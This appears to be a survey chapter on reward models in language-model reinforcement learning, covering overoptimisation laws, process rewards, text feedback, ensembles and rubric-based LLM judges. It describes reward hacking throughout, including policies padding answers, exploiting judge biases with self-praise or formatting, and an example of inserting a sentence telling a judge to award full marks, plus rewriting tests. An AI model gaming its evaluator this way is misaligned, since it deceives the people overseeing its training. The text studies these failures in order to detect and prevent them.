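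The same mechanism makes some scoring errors more harmful than they look. A bad response that gets the highest score leads directly to reward hacking. A bad response with only a middling score can also delay learning if it is common, because the policy shifts towards it first.

The theory has a practical implication for partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on prompts that each carried two formatting instructions. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise. When the untrained model already followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. When the model was about equally likely to follow either instruction at the start, both versions tended to work. There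 were exceptions, including cases where partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

They also tried to build a better accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ordering if all the worse responses score below the policy's average. Across four language models and 13 reward models, the new measure usually predicted the gain in the gold score better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so it's not a reliable way to choose a reward model.

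### One score per answer or one per step

An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a whole answer, so if a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, all ten steps share the same low score. Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, point out the opposite problem, that a correct final answer can reward faulty reasoning that reached it by luck. A *process reward model* scores each step instead. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one form of the reward for step $z_t$:

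$$r_t = \log q(z_t \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_t),$$

where $q$ is the model's estimate of the probability that the step is correct. Estimates of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.2 give rewards of −0.05, −0.11 and −1.61, so most of the penalty falls on the doubtful step.

If training adds up the rewards from this formula, the policy could raise its total by skipping steps. No step's reward can exceed zero, so a solution with twenty steps scored 0.95 each totals −1.03, while one with five such steps totals −0.26.

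Step scores are also harder to get right. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) cites several studies in which process reward models outperformed outcome models, particularly in mathematics, but notes that outcome scores are simpler to produce. Expert labels for every step are expensive. A common substitute is to have a model continue from the step many times and count how often it reaches the correct answer. If five of eight continuations succeed, the estimate is 0.625, and with a threshold of 0.5 the step counts as correct. This doesn't quite measure correctness, because a strong model may recover from a wrong step and a weak one may fail after a correct one.

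Chan and colleagues labelled reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another by combining such estimates with verdicts from language-model judges. They took a majority vote for each label and used the agreement between labellers to choose which labels to train on. Another approach learns which step is at fault using only the correctness of the final answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) does this by assuming that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step.

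Sources disagree about whether step scores are easier to exploit than outcome scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists process reward models as harder to hack than outcome models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a model rewards steps that merely look plausible, the policy may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also reports a risk of reward hacking when step scores have no clear link to the final answer.

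The more optimistic view relies on *potential-based shaping*, which rewards the policy for changes in a measure of progress $\Phi$. Suppose progress goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1 and then resets to 0 at the end. The extra rewards are +0.5, +0.5 and −1, which add up to 0, so they can't change which complete answer earns the most. This guarantee doesn't cover process reward models in general. If training adds a score for each step without subtracting the progress already rewarded, the extra rewards don't cancel, and a wrong answer with many plausible steps can earn more than a correct one. Even when they do cancel, the guarantee applies only to the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

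### Criticism in words

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit per answer, and much less when the policy almost always fails. At a pass rate of 1%, the average is 0.08 bits. Written criticism can name the mistake and suggest a correction. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used criticism to improve failed attempts, reports that training on scores alone needed about 2.2 times as many samples as its method.

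In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B using criticism from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Llama answered a prompt, read the criticism and revised its answer. Training then made the revised answer more likely in response to the prompt alone, so that Llama would do better on its first attempt.

If 95% of revisions succeed, all eight revisions in a group are correct about 66% of the time. Subtracting the group's average score then gives every revision an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. Song and colleagues therefore used the average score of the first attempts as the baseline. If a quarter of the first attempts were correct, each correct revision gets an advantage of +0.75.

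On Knights and Knaves, a set of logic puzzles about who is lying, first-attempt accuracy rose from 37.3% with ordinary GRPO to 80.2% with the revision method. A second method, which trained the policy to predict the criticism, reached 88.0%. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the gains were much smaller, from 52.6% to 54.8% with revision and 56.7% with prediction. The revision method did worse when the policy was told only whether its previous answer was correct, so the content of the criticism mattered. But the critic was about thirty times larger than the policy, and its comments probably passed on some of its problem-solving ability. The results therefore don't show how much criticism from a small evaluator would help.

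Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, avoided a stronger critic. Their policy wrote a program and received feedback such as an error message, plus a correct solution if one of its other attempts had succeeded. The same model then read the feedback and reassessed each token of its original program:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \text{feedback}, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

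If the model gave a token a probability of 60% before reading the feedback and 10% afterwards, that token's advantage is −1.79. Tokens whose probability barely changes get an advantage near 0. On recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Qwen3-8B reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO.

The method still beat GRPO when its token advantages were averaged into a single number per program, so the feedback helped even without credit for individual tokens. Giving each token its own advantage improved the result further. Much of the benefit seems to come from combining two sources of feedback. Accuracy was 39.9% with only the environment's output, 42.6% with only the model's own correct solutions, and 48.3% with both.

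The method depends on how well the policy can interpret feedback. It improved the smallest Qwen3 models only slightly, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Using written feedback to train the evaluator

Researchers can also use criticism to improve the evaluator instead of giving it to the policy. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on two tasks that no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment experiments. Two larger Claude models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, stood in for human experts. In each case, a copy of the smaller model served as a proxy for the expert. The researchers trained the policy on the proxy's scores, collected expert feedback on the policy's new outputs, updated the proxy and repeated the cycle.

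They measured the performance gap recovered, as in the weak-to-strong experiments. The ceiling was training on the expert's scores throughout, which took on the order of 100,000 expert grades. An unmodified proxy recovered 8% of the gap for Qwen and 39% for Haiku. Changing only the proxy's grading instructions recovered up to about 35% in both cases, with 50 times fewer expert grades for Qwen and 30 times fewer for Haiku. For Haiku, this was no better than leaving the proxy alone. Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's written assessments recovered about 80% for Qwen with up to 20 times fewer grades, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For Haiku, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer.

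For Qwen, the researchers also trained a proxy to predict only the expert's numerical scores, using as many examples as the largest fine-tuning run. Each update briefly restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps every time. With proxies trained on written assessments, they could run 500 to 800 steps between updates. When they removed the expert's score and kept only the written feedback, about 80% of the gain remained.

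This is good evidence that the expert's reasoning contained most of the useful information. However, the numerical proxy produced its score directly, while the others wrote an assessment first, so some of their robustness may come from reasoning during grading instead of from the training data. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and real experts may be less consistent than a language model.

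### Advantage correlation

Ye and Benton needed a cheap way to compare proxies before training on them. If one step changes each response's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, the expert's average score changes by about

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big].$$

Dividing by the standard deviations for each prompt, and then averaging over prompts, gives the *advantage correlation*:

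$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_y[A_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}} \mid x]}{\sigma[A_{\text{expert}} \mid x]\;\sigma[A_{\text{proxy}} \mid x]}\right].$$

In the three-answer example, the correlation between advantage and true quality is 1 for evaluator A and 0.5 for evaluator B. This matches the earlier result that training with A is twice as fast when the scores are divided by their standard deviation. Without that division, the first formula is the better guide, and it favours B by a factor of 25.

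Measuring the correlation within each prompt excludes agreement about the topics that prompts set. Two evaluators may both prefer stories about the sea to stories about tax returns, which raises the correlation between their raw scores. But the policy can't choose its topic, so it can't learn to write a better story from this preference.

The measure was most useful for comparing grading prompts made in similar ways, where those with a higher correlation usually led to better policies. It was less reliable for comparing different kinds of prompt. Prompts with example assessments often had a high correlation, but the policy overoptimised against them sooner than against written rubrics. The expert's score also sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. Estimating the correlation precisely took around 1,000 expert grades, which is a large part of the budget when the aim is to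 save expert time.

### Requirements for a training score

These results suggest requirements that a developer can check for a particular policy:

- The score has to separate the responses that the policy now writes, by more than the evaluator's own noise. Repeated grades of the same story from Opus 4.1 had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If two stories truly differ by 3 points, a single grade of each would put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. With the average of 16 grades each, this falls to about 3%, as long as the noise is independent.
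- The score has to keep separating responses as the policy changes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compared reward models that did about equally well when they picked the best of several responses from a fixed policy. When the researchers trained a policy on them with PPO, two of the models soon led to reward hacking. A developer therefore has to repeat the comparison with a trusted measure on new responses during the run.
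- The evaluator's errors must not follow a pattern that the policy can reach and exploit. Wahi notes that limiting how far the policy moves doesn't guarantee this, because an exploitable response may already be close to what the policy writes. This is the hardest requirement to check in advance, because the responses that reveal the error may be too rare to appear in a test sample until training has made them common.

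## Why quality falls when a learned score is pushed too far

If an evaluator overrates a rare answer, training can make that answer the policy's most common one. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each response $y$ by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then rescales. This exact solution, which DPO starts from, is called an *exponential tilt* of the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain bad answer with probability 0.001, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 7 points above all other answers, which it scores equally. With $\beta = 1$, the bad answer gets a weight of 0.001 × $e^7$ = 1.097, and the other answers together keep a weight of 0.999. After rescaling, the bad answer's probability is 1.097/2.096, or about 52%. The reward model was right about 99.9% of the starting policy's samples, so a test on 100 of them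 would miss the mistake about nine times out of ten.

The result depends on the size of the error relative to $\beta$. An error of 3 points would raise the bad answer's probability only to 2%, while an error of 7 points with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise it to 99.9%. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a paper on image generators, states that when rewards are either 0 or 1, no output can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was. With $\beta = 1$ that factor is 2.7, which would keep the bad answer below 0.3%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 22,000, which is too large to keep the bad answer rare.

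### Why quality often rises first

If the evaluator is mostly right, light training improves the policy before heavy training damages it. The table applies the formula to an example from Wahi with five possible answers, in which the evaluator overrates D and E:

| Answer | True quality | Score | Start | β = 1/6 | β = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.45 | 30% | 12.7% | 0.0% |
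| C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 16% | 55.3% | 19.5% |
| D | 0.4 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 24.9% | 47.1% |
| E | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5% | 5.7% | 33.3% |
| Average score | | | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Average true quality | | | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

At first, most of the probability moves from A, which is common and bad, to C, which is good. D and E are too rare to matter much. As $\beta$ falls further, C loses probability to D and E, which score higher, and true quality drops while the score keeps rising, which is called *overoptimisation*.

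Whether true quality rises at first depends on which answer the evaluator overrates. In a second version of the example, Wahi's evaluator overrates answer A, giving it the highest score, 0.9. Half of the policy's answers are already A, and true quality falls from the start.

### The laws of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quality changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. The main policy had 1.2 billion weights. The researchers optimised it against each proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

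With $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the initial improvement and $b$ describes the damage. Both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000. The second formula can't be exact for very small distances, because its slope at zero is infinite.

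Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, this is at $d = a/2b$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 responses. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, this is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 20.

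These distances don't show that reinforcement learning is safer, because it uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. This is partly because each step starts from an already changed policy, and some of the change is unrelated to the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

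Larger proxies did better. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for every proxy size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew. A modest fall in $b$ has a large effect because $b$ appears in an exponent. If $b$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from $d = 4.5$ to $d = 10.3$, and the gain at the peak rises from 1.8 to 3.1.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons didn't help, while training on 8,000 different comparisons helped substantially.

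The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This is encouraging for training a large model with a small evaluator, but Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, and neither policy was capable enough to manipulate its evaluator deliberately.

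Quality also falls when training uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits DPO and similar methods too, with GPT-4's comparisons as the gold measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

### How far the preference data can take a policy

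Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of true quality, then the gain in quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

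The bound models training as a choice among independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of $n$ such draws is about $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above average. A KL budget of $K$ allows a choice among roughly $e^K$ responses, which gives the first limit. The second limit arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and, in this model, provide no information about any others.

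The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. Ten times as many comparisons support an increase in KL divergence of about 2.3. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is roughly $\log n - 1$, so $n$ can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The gain in quality grows even more slowly. If $pM$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the upper limit rises from 3.9 to 4.9 standard deviations, so a hundred times as much data allows about 27% more improvement.

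To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000, and for each proxy found the value of $n$ with the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. With the two larger proxies and clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$. The experiment clearly shows that returns diminish, but gives weaker evidence for the exact formula.

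The result is more useful for deciding how a KL budget should grow than for setting one. Nobody knows $p$ for a real task, and the researchers found each peak with a gold measure that developers usually lack. They also selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and never trained a policy. The upper limit flattens as $K$ grows but does not fall, so it explains why further optimisation stops helping but not why quality then declines.

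### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation of 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." This is *Goodhart's law*. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided it into four mechanisms in 2018, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. In training they look like this:

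- **Regressional.** The score is true quality plus noise, so the highest-scoring responses are partly good and partly lucky. If quality has a variance of 1 and independent normal noise has a variance of 0.25, a response that scores 3 points above average is on average only 3 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4 points better.
- **Extremal.** A relationship that held in the evaluator's training data breaks down outside it. If longer answers were better throughout the data, a reward model may learn that length is always good. The policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps.
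- **Causal.** A feature goes along with quality but doesn't produce it. Informative answers tend to be longer, so the reward model rewards length, and the policy pads its answers without adding information. Here even a small increase in length is useless.
- **Adversarial.** The policy actively manipulates the evaluator, for instance by adding a sentence to its answer that tells a language-model judge to award full marks.

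Regressional errors alone can't explain the decline in the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. With normally distributed noise, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score, though by less than the proxy suggests. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal errors and think that larger reward models have a smaller $b$ because they score unfamiliar responses more accurately. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

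In the 2022 paper "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects from their models and warned that the laws might break down once models became capable of them. The survey by Wang and colleagues now lists manipulating judges and rewriting tests among known forms of reward hacking, so extrapolating the 2022 curves to current frontier models would be risky.

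### When quality need not fall

An imperfect score doesn't necessarily make quality fall. A constant error has no effect, and independent normal noise only slows the improvement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls a rise and then a fall in quality inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. But according to Wahi, the paper also describes conditions under which quality only rises, falls immediately, or falls and then recovers.

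A lot depends on how often very large errors occur. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true quality plus an error. If the error is independent of quality and *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, then true quality can rise without limit as the KL penalty weakens. (This assumes that quality itself has no upper bound and is also light-tailed.)

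If the error is *heavy-tailed*, some policies achieve an enormous score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in quality. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ is $1/t^2$. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises its average score by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 needs them only once in 10,000 responses for the same gain, at a KL divergence of about 0.001. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 points would take a KL divergence of 50.

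*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches an even more pessimistic conclusion in a similar model. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases.

Real reward models may be safer than this. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores from two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion weights, were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13. But light tails guarantee an improvement only if errors are independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think that in practice they are not. A bounded score rules out the catastrophic case but still allows an ordinary decline in quality,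 as Wahi's five answers show.

### A failure that average accuracy hides

The tilt also predicts which kinds of failure will become more common. To a first approximation, they are the ones that score higher on average than the outcomes they can replace, even if they score lower than successes.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with a simulated robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer, a learned reward model, estimated from camera images whether the arm had succeeded. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC for telling successes from failures was 0.850, which looks respectable.

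After the researchers trained a policy on Robometer's scores, its success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2% to 27.4%. But the rate at which the arm opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points, from 14.1% to 25.0%. When they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A developer who checked only Robometer's accuracy and the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

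Robometer looked accurate because most failures were easy to recognise. In many of them the arm achieved very little, and these scored low. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of all failures, and Robometer could hardly tell them from successes, with an AUROC of 0.539. The overall figure is a weighted average:

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 \approx 0.850.$$

Even an AUROC of 0.5 on the wrong-drawer attempts would have left the total at 0.84.

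The average scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Both outcomes scored far above average, so the tilt should make both more common at the expense of the low-scoring failures. If every attempt had the average score of its group, a tilt with $\beta = 0.5$ would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. This $\beta$ is only illustrative, but the measured rates after training were similar, at about 27% and 25%.

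The same pattern appeared on a physical robot. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on Robometer and 10.0% for policies trained on the completion signal.

This suggests that developers can check for the problem before training by running the starting policy, labeling its failures by type, and comparing each type's average score with that of the outcomes it might replace. The check needed 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. It was correct in all nine main studies, and in seven of these Luo and colleagues made the prediction before training. In a second task, stacking a particular cube, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

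Gentler training only slowed the growth of these failures, but changing the score worked. After each attempt, the researchers put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original position, rendered the images again, and scored the new images with Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earned nothing, and training raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9.

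The experiments cover two simple tasks, and the check can detect only failures that someone has defined and that the starting policy sometimes produces. The mathematics isn't specific to robots, though. A language model's polite but wrong answers might play the same role as the wrong drawer if most of its other failures are obviously bad.

### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but leaves the faulty score in place. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this objection and argues that correcting the score is more direct.

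The penalty does give a guarantee if the evaluator's errors all lie in a range of width $w$. Wahi notes that training can then increase the average error by at most $w\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$. At a KL divergence of 0.02, this limit is a tenth of the range. At 2, it is the whole range and so guarantees nothing, and useful training often goes past 2.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty had no measurable benefit beyond stopping the policy earlier. The gold score depended on the KL divergence the policy had reached, with or without the penalty, though they caution that this could be sensitive to training settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) later reported a consistent result with a language model as the evaluator. Across penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1, reward hacking was similar, as measured by a stronger judge.

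A strong enough penalty can prevent the decline, but it can also limit how good the policy becomes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a policy with 1.4 billion weights on the scores of a reward model with 44 million. They flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. A penalty weight of 0.2 eliminated overoptimisation, but the final policy was considerably worse than it could have been.

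Early stopping achieves much the same result without a penalty, provided the developer knows when to stop. Under the reinforcement learning law, a policy at $x$ times the distance of the peak keeps a fraction $x(1 - \log x)$ of the peak gain, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$. Stopping at half the distance keeps 85% of the gain, stopping at twice the distance keeps 61%, and stopping at 2.7 times the distance keeps none. If the peak's location is uncertain, it is therefore better to stop too early than too late.

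The training score can't show where quality peaks, because the score is still rising at that point. HedgeTune, the method in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, adjusts how strongly best-of-n and similar methods rely on the score, but according to Wahi it also needs an independent measure of quality.

Developers can also collect new labels partway through and retrain the reward model on what the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gain. With $b = 0.4$ and $d = 4.5$, two rounds would raise it from 1.8 to 3.0. They did not test this estimate, which assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances of the rounds add up. It must fail if the rounds become too short.

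### Reward-model ensembles

If different reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them may not fool the rest. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data, with different random starting values for the final layer and a different order of examples. They combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar r - \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{5}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2.$$

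Suppose one model mistakenly gives a bad response a score of 9, while four others give it 2, 1, 2 and 1. A good response gets 3, 3, 2, 3 and 3 from the same models. The bad response has the higher mean, 3.0 to 2.8, but the good response has the higher minimum, 2 to 1. The good response also scores higher under the third method with $\lambda = 0.5$, by 2.7 to −1.6.

With best-of-n and up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the two cautious methods showed no overoptimisation, even with noisy labels. The mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy. Final gold scores were about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy.

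Under PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty twenty times larger. KL penalties are probably most useful as a small addition to a more robust score. However, the researchers chose the penalty weights by comparing final gold scores, which a developer without a gold measure couldn't do.

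Ensembles suit small evaluators. Training five copies of a small reward model takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one, and the cautious methods still helped when the reward model was about as large as the policy. However, every response needs five evaluations instead of one.

Ensembles of reward models can't correct a mistake that all their members share. If all five models overrate the same bad answer by 7 points, the lowest of their scores is also 7 points too high, and a penalty for disagreement subtracts nothing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found several kinds of reward hacking that survived for this reason. Ensembles whose members came from separate pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but they did not eliminate the problem.

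The ensemble members in Coste and colleagues' experiments all came from the same pretrained model, so their success is somewhat surprising. Perhaps much of the overoptimisation there came from random label errors, which affect each member a little differently. Real human labels also contain systematic errors, which all the members are likely to learn.

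## Language models as judges during reinforcement learning

A general-purpose language model can grade answers as soon as someone writes it a prompt, whereas a reward model must first be trained on thousands of comparisons. A developer can change what the language model rewards by editing the prompt. The language model also usually encodes far more knowledge of the subject than a small reward model. But a policy can still learn to produce answers that the judge accepts but the developer didn't want.

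### From written principles to rubrics

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022), an early method of this kind, has two stages. In the first, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer against a written set of principles, revises it, and is fine-tuned on the revision. In the second, a model compares pairs of answers against the principles, and its preferences replace human preferences in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues) cites follow-up work in which a single short principle, about doing what is best for humanity, partly improved behaviour beyond a handwritten list of specific problems.

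Constitutional AI uses a language model's comparisons to train a separate reward model, which then scores the policy's answers. With *rubric rewards*, which Plesner and colleagues used, the judge itself scores every answer the policy writes during training. The reward is the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that the judge marks as met.

Suppose the prompt asks at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Answer A is a plain paragraph that gives the usual age range and the peak age. Answer B has neat headings for everything the rubric mentions, but under "peak age" and "causes" it offers only generalities. The weights and verdicts here are invented:

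| Criterion | Weight | A, judge | A, expert | B, judge | B, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the usual range, 1 to 4 years | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the peak age, 2 to 3 years | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why the risk falls with age | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is well organised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The judge made two mistakes in eight verdicts, but they reversed the ranking of the two answers. If these were the only answers in a GRPO group, B would get an advantage of +1 and A would get −1. B's layout would also earn reward on other prompts, because criteria such as "well organised" appear in many rubrics.

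### Higher scores for worse answers

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts whose rubrics had about 30 criteria each, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the model answered 1,000 difficult HealthBench prompts that shared no prompts or criteria with the training data. Both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded these answers, with Sonnet's grades serving as the gold measure. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token, so using it to grade every training answer would have been too expensive.

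Both scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept climbing to 72%. Sonnet's score fell more steeply on science questions, dropping about 22 points from its peak by step 600. The training reward did not reflect these declines, averaging 98% in the medical run between steps 400 and 600.

Almost all of the judge's errors favoured the policy. At step 600 of the medical run, GPT-4o mini judged 41.5% of all criteria to be met where Sonnet judged them unmet, and the reverse happened for only 2.5%. Answers from late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and on the science prompts all of them hit the length limit.

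Sonnet's scores could also be wrong. Yang and colleagues note that a constant bias in either judge can't make one score fall while the other rises. However, an error that grows as the policy's style changes could do this, for example if Sonnet penalized heavy formatting more than an expert would. The empty lists make a real decline in quality the more likely explanation, but no people graded the answers.

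### Adding a known bias to a judge

Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the total effect of the judge's biases and $\varepsilon$ is noise. In their definition, hacking happens when training raises the average $B$ while the average $r_{\text{true}}$ stays flat or falls.

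To observe $B$ directly, the researchers added their own bias to the reward. One copy of Qwen3.5-27B graded each answer against the rubric, and a second copy added 0.5 to the reward if the answer showed a particular irrelevant habit. An answer graded 0.4 with the habit therefore received 0.9, more than an answer graded 0.8 without it. The four habits tested were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each habit on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following tasks in VerInstruct.

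Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs and was especially harmful when self-praise earned a bonus. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8. Training without the added bias raised the score to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Scores on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, often barely changed. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the rewarded preferences, which would make it a poor check for hacking.

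The time before hacking began varied widely. The researchers compared it with how strongly each habit was associated with successful answers in the first 60 steps, measured by an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 means that the habit is more common in successful answers. For example, if 20% of successful answers and 32% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise, the odds of self-praise are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53.

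| Dataset | Rewarded habit | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

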